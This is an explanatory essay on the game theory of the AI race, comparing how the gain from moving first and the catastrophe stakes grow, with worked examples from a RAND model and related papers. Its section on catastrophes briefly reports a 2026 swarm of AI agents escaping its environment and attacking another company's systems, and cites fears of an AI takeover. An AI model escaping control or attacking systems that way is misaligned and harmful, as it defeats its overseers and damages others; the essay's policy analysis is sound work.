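# Whether the stakes of winning the AI race or the stakes of catastrophe rise faster as AI grows more capable

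## Racing stakes, catastrophe stakes and the question of which grows faster

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals. As the systems improve, the gap between the benefits of winning and the consequences of falling behind widens. More capable systems could also do more harm if they were uncontrolled or misused, and a developer in a hurry has less time to prevent it. People who study the race disagree about whether the stakes of winning or the stakes of catastrophe grow faster. The answer affects whether rivals could keep an agreement to slow down and whether they should seek one early or late.

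### Who races, and for what

The leading companies are mostly American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete with one another and with Chinese firms such as Alibaba. Governments are competing too. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, begins by declaring that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. China may have slightly different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities.

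Most accounts put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at or near the finish line of the race. AGI is AI that can do most or all of the thinking work people do, though definitions vary. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) from the research organisation RAND, also counts military tasks. The threshold is unclear enough that some industry leaders spoke of AGI's arrival when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Superintelligence, which lies beyond AGI, is AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every field.

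Abraham and colleagues write that the winner would gain influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. The loser may still benefit, since it can adopt the technology once someone else has built it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, describes a much starker contest. It argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States has to win. This argument relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that AI could give a state such a lead as a premise that needs its own defence.

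Several papers question this premise. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would neither enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defence against one. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that the race may not be winner-take-all if several actors reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery spread it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what "leading" means: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long? Having a slightly better model for a few months does not obviously lead to military domination.

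### What could go wrong

Three kinds of catastrophe come up repeatedly: loss of control over AI systems, misuse of them, and war between great powers.

Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. This became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, escaped its intended environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, causing little damage. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is among the executives who have called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at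 Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

In cases of misuse, the system does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the usual examples. Fearon thinks misuse is a more likely threat to national security than a great-power war, because AGI could give small groups and individuals access to weapons of mass destruction.

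Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state might strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fearon argues that such a breakthrough is unlikely, but this offers limited reassurance because leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true.

Racing makes this worse mostly by shortening the time for precautions. Brundage observed in 2025 that developers reported external safety tests lasting from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He attributes the speed-up partly to more practised testing and partly to competition. Speeding up development by cutting safety work is called reckless racing.

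The direction of the effect is less certain for war. Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. A faster race could then be safer, if governments can observe each other's progress. Her argument depends heavily on that condition, and she concedes that a state betting on a temporary lead may prefer secrecy.

### The two stakes and three comparisons

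*Racing stakes* are the difference between what an actor gets by winning the race and what it gets by losing it. If an actor speeds up and its rival does not, the actor's expected gain is only part of this difference, because it might have won anyway and might still lose. This expected gain is the *first-mover gain*, *g*.

*Catastrophe stakes*, *c*, are the expected harm that hurried development adds by making disaster more likely. They equal the added probability of disaster multiplied by the *catastrophe loss*, *D*, which is the harm if the disaster happens. They exclude danger that would remain even at a careful pace.

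For illustration, suppose winning is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth 20, so its racing stakes are 80. If speeding up alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, *g* is 20% of 80, or 16. If *D* is 500 and speeding up alone also adds four percentage points to the chance of disaster, *c* is 4% of 500, or 20.

Discussions of the race often run together three comparisons that these numbers keep apart.

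- **Which is larger now?** Racing stakes, by 80 to 20.
- **Which grows faster?** Let racing stakes rise by 20% a year and catastrophe stakes by 50%. After one year they stand at 96 and 30. The gap has widened from 60 to 66, even though the smaller quantity is growing faster. At those rates it takes until the seventh year for catastrophe stakes to overtake.
- **Which changes more through one actor's own choice?** While the rival holds back, speeding up brings the state 16 and adds 20 in expected harm. Restraint pays, although racing stakes are four times as large as catastrophe stakes.

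What an actor should do depends on how much its own choice changes its expected gain and the expected harm, and the answer can change with the rival's behaviour. Suppose the rival is already racing, and a second racer adds only one percentage point of danger. Joining in raises the state's chance of winning from 30% back to 50%, which is again worth 16, and adds only 5 in expected harm. So the state races, even though this world is more dangerous than the one in which it would have held back.

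Public statements about the race tend to mix these comparisons. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said of China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." His claim is about the size of the racing stakes and leaves open how much of a lead the United States would lose by a particular slowdown. Similarly, Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of the whole danger, and the share that one company could remove by slowing down alone may be far smaller.

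### Equilibrium and the games rivals play

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on what a rival does. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would both rather sit together than apart. If both are at one shop, neither gains by leaving for the other, so each shop is an equilibrium, though one friend may still wish they had met elsewhere. A game can therefore have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be stable without being good.

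In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Suppose two bakeries on the same street are deciding whether to open on Sundays. If only one opens, it takes customers from the other. So both open, share much the same weekly trade as before, and give up their day off. A promise to stay shut does not help unless something enforces it, since each baker would gain by breaking it.

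A *coordination game*, as the term is used here, is one in which each side's best reply is to do what the other does, whether that is restraint or racing. It is also called an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. For example, two rowers who share a boat have arranged to meet at the river at six in the morning. Each would do best to come if they expect the other to come, and to stay in bed if they don't. Both prefer the outing and neither is tempted to cheat, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will come.

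That doubt can be enough to keep both rowers in bed. Suppose the outing is worth 10 to each rower, a morning's sleep is worth 7, and waiting alone on the bank is worth 0. A rower who thinks the other has an even chance of turning up can expect 5 from going and 7 from staying in bed. Staying in bed is *risk-dominant*, meaning it is the safer bet when each rower is quite unsure what the other will do, even though both would be happier on the water. If the outing were worth 20, going would be the safer bet as well as the better outcome.

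Relative growth matters because it can change the game that two states are playing. The state in the numerical example faces a coordination game if its rival is in the same position. If racing stakes rise from 80 to 120 and nothing else changes, the gain from speeding up first becomes 24, which exceeds the added harm of 20. Restraint is then no longer the best reply to restraint, and the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still be better off holding back, because racing together keeps the odds of winning even while increasing the danger. If the added harm had also grown, say to 30, it would still exceed the gain, and the states would still be in a coordination game.

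### Two answers, and what they imply about timing

On one view, the stakes of winning grow faster than the stakes of catastrophe, so restraint becomes ever harder. AI has begun to speed up its own development, so a small lead today could become a large one, and a state has more to lose by pausing at the wrong moment. A state might tolerate second place in chatbots but not in military power. President Trump reasoned similarly in September 2026. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he played down the need for checks because he did not want to cede the country's edge to China. Roussel and colleagues, who favour a moratorium on superintelligence, describe a similar argument from their critics, that each state has reason to defect even if both accept that racing could end in catastrophe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to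 an October 2025 public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba's roadmap towards it, with more than $53 billion of investment.

The opposing view is that the danger grows faster than the prize, so restraint comes to serve each side's own interest. A winner that loses control of its system gains very little. Bauschard asks those who expect AI to sweep aside every other source of national power why they assume the United States would still control something that strong. On this reasoning, arguments that the prize is enormous also imply that the danger is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Roussel and colleagues argue that states could come to want a moratorium for selfish reasons as they perceive more danger. There is some precedent for adversaries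 jointly restraining themselves over a shared risk, and Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention.

The disagreement is partly factual. People differ on how much control a winner would keep, how much danger haste adds and how long a lead lasts. It is also partly about perception, because leaders who do not believe in a danger will not be restrained by it, however fast it grows. The same split appears in competition between companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, observe that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if the firm itself slows down, but that rivals with a common interest in avoiding a bad outcome can restrain each other. They ask when profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention.

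If the stakes of winning grow faster than the stakes of catastrophe, the best time to seek an agreement is early, while the temptation to break it is still small. Each year of delay would then mean that a deal needs heavier penalties and more inspections. If the stakes of catastrophe grow faster, an early agreement may fail because the parties are not alarmed enough, while a later one may need little enforcement. Waiting would still be risky, because the growing danger that would push the parties to negotiate could cause a catastrophe before they reach a deal.

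Amodei gives a separate reason why an agreement can come too soon. He writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. His argument depends on how much researchers could learn in the extra time, so it could hold whichever stakes are growing faster.

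Abraham and colleagues stress that a country will want to speed up if it believes its rival will, so even governments that both want restraint need some way to verify what the other is doing. They would need to start building it before they knew whether the stakes of winning or the stakes of catastrophe were growing faster.

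## When the shared risk outweighs the gain from moving first

In Abraham and colleagues' model of the race, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to speed up by taking resources away from safety work. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and it gives an exact condition for when two self-interested rivals can both keep to the baseline pace.

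### The gain from racing alone

The country that comes first receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later, so the racing stakes are *A* − *B*. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country races, both lose *c*, the catastrophe stakes.

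Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it races, it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Racing therefore changes its payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*, and the part before the cost is the first-mover gain:

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If *g* is greater than *c*, racing is the better choice for each country whatever its rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is less than *c*, each country does best to show restraint when its rival does, and they are in a coordination game.

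In the earlier numerical example, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, which gives the same *g* of 16. The table shows each country's expected payoff when *c* is 10 and when it is 25.

| Outcome | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back: each country | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| One races: the racing country | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| One races: the careful country | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 19 |
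| Both race: each country | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 35 |

When *c* is 10, a country that races gets 66 instead of 60 if its rival is careful, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 50 each, although they could each have had 60 if both had been careful. When *c* is 25, a country that races against a careful rival gets 51 instead of 60, so mutual restraint holds without anyone enforcing it.

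The formula also limits *g* to half the racing stakes, because racing alone can raise the chance of winning from 50% to at most 100%. With stakes of 80, any *c* above 40 gives a coordination game. If cutting safety work barely helped, so that the slower country still won 45% of the time, *g* would be only 4. The speed a developer gains by being reckless therefore matters as much as the size of the prize. Benefits that reach winner and loser equally, such as a cure both can use, raise *A* and *B* by the same amount and leave *g* unchanged.

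Mutual racing, however, remains an equilibrium at any value of *c*. Once one country is racing, both lose *c* whatever the other does. By racing too, the other gets 50 instead of 34 when *c* is 10, and 35 instead of 19 when *c* is 25. The gain is 16 at any value of *c*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related trap, in which competition pushes firms to invest and deploy even though they expect a net loss.

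### How sure each side must be

When *c* exceeds *g*, both countries holding back and both countries racing are equilibria, so each country has to guess what the other will do. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back, but the threshold follows from their payoffs. Holding back is better than racing by *c* − *g* if the rival also holds back, and worse by *g* if the rival races. Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the rival holds back is greater than *g*/*c*.

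That chance is 64% when *c* is 25, 50% when *c* is 32, and 10% when *c* is 160. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant only when *c* is more than 2*g*, here 32. This is a calculation from the model, not a result in the RAND study. When *c* is between 16 and 32, an agreement would be stable once both sides trusted it, but a country with no idea what its rival will do should race.

Inspections are most useful in this range. If they raised each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 50% to 70%, both would hold back at a *c* of 25 but not at a *c* of 18, where restraint requires 89% confidence. At a *c* of 10, even perfect inspections would fail because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing, so an agreement would also need penalties.

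Game theorists have disagreed about how much this kind of doubt should matter. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance, proposed in 1988 that rational players would choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Harsanyi later withdrew that view and took risk dominance as the criterion. Some evidence suggests that people respond to risk dominance. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that people cooperate more often in a stag hunt when cooperating is the best choice under a wider range of beliefs about the other player.

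In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) offers a reason why anyone would start out in the worse equilibrium. Two tenants share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn it down, so a tenant might as well light candles if the other does. Conitzer suggests that the tenants used to burn tiny, harmless candles, and when only large ones were on sale, each still expected the other to light them. AI developers may likewise be so used to everyone pressing ahead that they expect it to continue even when the next step is far more dangerous. In the terms of the RAND model, *c* has grown larger than *g*, but developers' expectations have not changed.

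### When a second racer adds danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that two reckless racers are no more dangerous than one, and they list this among the model's limitations. Without that assumption, the model needs two values for the cost, *c*₁ when one country races and *c*₂ when both do.

Racing against a careful rival brings a gain of *g* and adds *c*₁ in expected harm. Racing against a rival that is already racing brings the same gain but adds *c*₂ − *c*₁ in expected harm. If *c*₂ − *c*₁ is greater than *g*, restraint is the best reply even to a racing rival, so mutual racing is not an equilibrium. When *g* is 16, four games are possible.

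| *c*₁ | *c*₂ | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 30 | Hold back | Race | Coordination game |
| 10 | 40 | Race | Hold back | Chicken |
| 25 | 50 | Hold back | Hold back | Harmony |

*Chicken* is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the table's example, a lone racer gets 66 and its careful rival 34, but if both race they get 20 each. Each country would like to race while the other gives way, so the advantage goes to whichever first convinces its rival that it will not stop. If both commit to racing at the same time, both get the worst result. In *harmony*, each side does better by holding back, no matter what the other does, so they need no agreement.

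Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. With a single fixed *c*, chicken would require the careful country to be the likelier winner, and also either a larger prize for coming second or a negative cost of haste. If *c*₂ can differ from *c*₁, none of these conditions is necessary, but the second racer must add more danger than the first.

How much danger a second racer adds depends on where the danger comes from. Conitzer analyzes two extreme cases of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. Each of two players decides whether to start the process. Starting it gives that player a benefit of 1 and causes an expected damage of *r* to both.

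If the damages add up, a second process adds exactly as much danger as the first. At an *r* of 3/4 the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 3/2 each does better by holding back whatever the other does. Because the added danger is equal, there is no coordination game in between. At the other extreme, either every such process ends in disaster or none does, so a second one adds no danger, and an *r* of 3/2 gives a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between these two extremes.

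There is also a middle case close to the RAND model. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm whenever either one races, even if the careful country wins. Suppose instead that the danger comes only from the winner's system. A lone racer wins 70% of the time, so it causes only 70% of the expected harm that two racers would. The second country therefore makes the world safer by competing without racing, because this preserves a 30% chance that a careful developer wins. With the same prizes as before, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until *c*₂ reaches about 23, a coordination game from there to about 53, and a harmony game above that.

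Two racers could also make each other more careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race in which every party badly wants to be first would draw resources away from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Both arguments are reasons to think *c*₂ is larger than *c*₁, but the difference would have to exceed *g* to rule out mutual racing.

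A smaller difference between *c*₁ and *c*₂ can still favor restraint. If each country thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back, restraint is the better choice when *c*₂ is more than 2*g*. When *c*₁ is 25 and *g* is 16, a second racer has to add more than 16 to make mutual racing unstable, but only more than 7 to make restraint the better choice.

Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result by letting firms change speed at any time. In their model, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both racing and restraint can be equilibria when it is intermediate, and only restraint is when it is high. A firm that pauses can benefit because its rival, which also wants to avoid disaster, can respond by slowing down. In the one-shot RAND game, the rival has already chosen, so one country's restraint cannot influence the other's.

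### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who defend racing describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out this argument and rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume, as racers often do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and they conclude that the race itself would be extremely dangerous. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds conditions for cooperation only after adding catastrophic risks that accumulate.

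The fact that countries are racing does not show that racing benefits them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race when it is not in their interest, like cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing what is inside. In the RAND model, mutual racing is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game, so seeing two countries race does not reveal which game they are in.

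*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, answers Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement. Ash had argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50%, because a country that held back would be helpless if its rival secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it.

In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds. If one side builds and keeps control, it gains *W* and the other loses the same amount. If it loses control, both lose *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters. Let *q* be the chance that the winner keeps control. Building alone has an expected gain of *qW* and an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*D*. These are *g* and *c*, and the model has the same structure as the RAND game.

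The title is right only when (1 − *q*)*D* is greater than *qW*. Below that point the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as the essay's author accepts. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom has to exceed 50%, close to Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The author considers nine a conservative ratio and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. A commenter objected that a leader might see winning quickly as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely, which would make the ratio smaller and the threshold higher.

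If *W* is 100, *D* is 900 and the chance of doom is 12%, building alone has an expected value of 88 − 108, or −20, so neither side gains by breaking an agreement not to build that the other keeps. But keeping the agreement is the better choice only for a side that is at least 81% sure the other will keep it too. If a side has no idea what the other will do, restraint becomes the safer bet only when the chance of doom passes 18%. The author argues that such a treaty would not strictly need enforcement once both sides were sure of each other, and that the hard part is verification and assurance, which in this example would have to bring each side to that 81%.

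Ash's fear of losing also makes trust more difficult, though the author is right that it cannot turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, since nobody loses the race if nobody builds. If the loss from losing the race were 300 instead of 100, each side would need to be about 90% sure that the other wouldn't build.

In a reply to a comment, the author adds that a system built by the losing side might also escape control. If each system had an independent 12% chance of causing doom, the case for restraint would be much stronger. Building when a rival was already building would then add enough danger to outweigh the gain, and neither side would want to build, regardless of what the other did. With these payoffs, this holds once each system's chance of causing doom passes about 11%.

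The argument is weakest when the proposal is to slow down rather than to stop. In the RAND model, holding back means building AGI carefully, so one side still loses the race and some danger remains. Suppose a careful pace reduces the chance of doom from 12% to 10%, and racing alone again raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If both sides hold back, each has an expected payoff of −90, while a side that races alone can expect about −73. Each is therefore tempted to race, but if both do, each can expect −108. A 12% chance of doom would be enough to sustain a ban, but under a slowdown it leaves both sides in a prisoner's dilemma. The careful pace would have to reduce the danger to about 8% before a side did best by holding back when the other did.

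## How the game changes if the prize or the risk grows faster

The first-mover gain *g* and the catastrophe stakes *c* would both change as AI improves, so two rivals could end up in a different game without changing their behavior. The timing depends on where *g* and *c* start and how fast each grows. The next two examples use invented numbers.

### If the danger grows faster

Suppose *g* starts at 16 and grows by about 35% a year, while *c* starts at only 4 but grows by about 82% a year. With *t* in years:

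*g* = 16e^(0.3*t*) and *c* = 4e^(0.6*t*)

The last column of the table shows how sure each country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is its own best choice.

| Year | *g* | *c* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | Certainty is not enough |
| 2 | 29 | 13 | Certainty is not enough |
| 4 | 53 | 44 | Certainty is not enough |
| 5 | 72 | 80 | 89% |
| 6 | 97 | 146 | 66% |
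| 7 | 131 | 267 | 49% |
| 8 | 176 | 486 | 36% |

The countries begin in a prisoner's dilemma. After about 4.6 years, *c* equals *g*, and restraint can hold without penalties. Restraint becomes the safer choice after about 6.9 years, when *c* is twice *g*.

The temptation to break an agreement, *g* − *c*, rises from 12 at the start to 16 after 2.3 years and then falls. A government that watched only the first two years would see agreements becoming harder to keep and might wrongly conclude that the prize was growing faster than the danger.

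The crossing date is also very sensitive to the growth rates. If the exponent for *c* were 0.4*t* instead of 0.6*t*, *c* would still grow faster than *g*, but it would take almost 14 years to catch up. At the original growth rates in the invented example, governments that recognised only half of *c* would reach the crossing 2.3 years late. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar shift from preemption to a mutual pause as states perceive a higher cost of catastrophe.

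Those years could be very dangerous. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe stays the same, so that *c* grows only because the hazard rate does. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it starts at 0.5% a year while both countries race, it reaches 8% a year at the first crossing and 32% by the time restraint is the safer bet. The chance that the race has caused a disaster is about 12% by the first date and 41% by the second.

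Most of that danger falls in the period when an agreement is possible but the rivals may not trust each other enough to keep it. If inspections could make each side 90% sure that the other would keep the agreement, both could stop after about five years, when the accumulated chance of disaster is about 14%. The inspectors would have to be ready before the agreement was worth signing.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a policy that would suit this waiting period, although it doesn't tie the policy to a crossing date. It recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and keep its long-term options open. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it. Its measures include a more resilient AI ecosystem and defences against rivals'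 AI-enabled military capabilities.

Waiting for the danger to grow can also make firms less willing to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far capabilities are ahead of safety, and existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. Rival firms can pause while safety catches up if it is only a little behind. If it is far behind, pausing means giving up growth for a long time while a disaster could still happen, so both firms keep racing. The simple example leaves this out because it assumes that holding back always avoids all of *c*.

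In Conitzer's game of recursive self-improvement, the players need no agreement at first. Suppose each process gives a benefit of 1 to whoever starts it and does expected damage *r*, and the damages add up. If *r* is only 1/4, both players start and get 1/2 each, which is better than the 0 they would get if neither did. The prisoner's dilemma begins when *r* passes 1/2 and ends when it passes 1. If a second process adds no danger, there is no prisoner's dilemma. Both players gain from racing until *r* reaches 1, and then they are in a stag hunt. Players could therefore race harmlessly for a long time and then suddenly need to stop.

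### If the prize grows faster

Now let the prize have the faster growth rate and the danger the higher starting point:

*g* = 8e^(0.6*t*) and *c* = 16e^(0.3*t*)

At the start *c* is twice *g*, so each country needs to be only 50% sure that the other will hold back in order to hold back itself. It needs to be 67% sure after one year and 91% sure after two. After about 2.3 years *g* overtakes *c*, and even a country certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing.

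The two countries should therefore settle early, but an agreement that relies only on trust will stop working at the crossing. For it to hold, the penalty for racing must be more than 9 in year 3, 35 in year 4 and 89 in year 5. Both countries could agree at the outset to penalties that rise to stay above these levels. They would still have a reason to want the penalties later, because in year 5 each country is 72 worse off if both race than if both hold back. The early years give them time to build the means of enforcement before either is tempted to cheat.

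They could also slow the growth of *g*. In year 4, *g* would have to be 40% smaller for restraint to hold without a penalty. A binding promise to share the benefits of AGI would reduce *g* by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. A limit on computing power would also reduce *g* if it reduced the speed that a reckless developer could gain.

The window might close before the 2.3-year mark if a head start lasts. A country that expects the prize to be much larger in year 4 may begin racing secretly in year 2, even though racing is not yet worthwhile on that year's figures. An agreement made in the first year would need inspections before it needed large penalties.

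### When AGI could arrive at any time

In both examples the rivals know how *g* and *c* will develop, but they may not know when the race will end. Abraham and colleagues model this uncertainty by repeating their game. In each round both countries choose a pace. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive, the countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI, and they play again. Otherwise AGI arrives and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game.

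Call the interim return *h* for each country if both hold back, and *f* for a country that races alone. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, it collects *p*/(1 − *p*) interim returns on average before AGI arrives. That is nine when *p* is 0.9 and one when *p* is 0.5. Racing against a careful rival changes each of those returns by *f* − *h* and the final payoff by *g* − *c*. Restraint holds if

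((1 − *p*)/*p*)(*g* − *c*) < *h* − *f*

The table gives the left-hand side for two values of *c*, with *g* at 16.

| | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | 0.67 | 6 |
| *c* = 25 | −1 | −9 |

Suppose that in the first row, holding back earns 1 more per round than racing alone, perhaps because careful products have fewer accidents. Restraint holds when *p* is 0.9, since 0.67 is less than 1. It fails when *p* is 0.5, because the end of the race is close enough for the first-mover gain to outweigh the steady income from being careful.

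In the second row, *c* is larger than *g*, so a nearer arrival has the opposite effect. Suppose racing earns 3 more per round because faster developers sell better products. When *p* is 0.9, the countries race for the income even though the final gamble is bad for them. When *p* is 0.5, the danger is close enough to outweigh the income, and the countries hold back. A nearer arrival therefore strengthens the effect of whichever is larger, *g* or *c*.

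Abraham and colleagues list a high *p* among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but in their formula it helps only when *g* is greater than *c*. They also keep *p* fixed, leaving for future work the case in which accumulating knowledge makes AGI more likely with each round. The effect of a rise in *p* would depend on when it happened. In the first invented example, news that AGI was imminent would strengthen the temptation to race if it came in year 3, but the case for restraint if it came in year 7.

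In the game so far, each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. If countries can respond to each other, restraint becomes easier. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" agreement, under which both hold back until either one races, and then both race for good. A country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise its rival speeds up too, which removes the advantage but leaves the danger.

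If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition for restraint reduces to *c* > (1 − *p*)*g*. With *g* at 16, *c* has to be above 8 when *p* is 0.5, but only above 1.6 when *p* is 0.9. Countries can therefore show restraint for a long time in a race that would be a prisoner's dilemma if played once.

This depends on catching the cheat within a round. If detection takes a year instead of a month, the relevant 1 − *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within a year, which is much higher. Faster detection can therefore partly substitute for a larger *c*. As AGI gets closer, inspections have to get faster to sustain the same agreement.

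Cooperation can also break down if everyone knows when the race will end. Abraham and colleagues note that when players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they race in every round. They will race in the last round whatever happened earlier, so the threat of racing then can't deter anyone from racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

The argument needs the last round to be a prisoner's dilemma, and in the first invented example it isn't. If each year is a separate round, a country that races alone in year 2 gains about 16. By year 7 the countries are in a coordination game, and its rival can punish it by racing then. This threat is credible in the sense that racing is the best reply to racing, but carrying it out would leave both countries 267 worse off, so they might prefer to forgive and start again.

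### Wonder weapons and first strikes

Root starts from the one-shot game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Most of the complications Root then adds make cooperation harder.

Root next adds "wonder weapons", destabilising arms that breakthroughs on the way to AGI might make possible. Further versions add repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike. All three additions strengthen the incentives to compete and make the situation less stable. The last version adds accumulating existential and systemic risks from misuse, misaligned systems or the spread of dangerous technology. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

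Wonder weapons raise the racing stakes, because the loser of the race is also at the winner's mercy. Accumulating risk raises *c*. Which comes first could matter a great deal. If the weapons do, the countries have to get through a period of sabotage and possible first strikes before the shared danger is large enough to make them cooperate.

Repetition worsens the outcome in Root's sequence but can improve it in Abraham and colleagues' model. One possible reason is that a grim trigger works only if the injured side can still retaliate. A country that has only fallen behind can speed up in the next round, but one that has lost its data centres or its nuclear deterrent may not get another round.

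Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would be particularly useful in Root's middle games, because a country that can survive an attack has less need to strike first and gives its rival less reason to attack.

### When the prize is itself the danger

The invented examples treat *g* and *c* as growing independently. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence link the two. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and states know it, three dangers follow.

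The first is war. A system that could defeat any military could also disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

The leading state could avoid an attack if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide its progress, but that is difficult when the project needs enormous data centres. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Spying by the rival leaves the leader little better off, because the lead disappears if the rival can steal the technology, and the rival has more reason to attack if it cannot.

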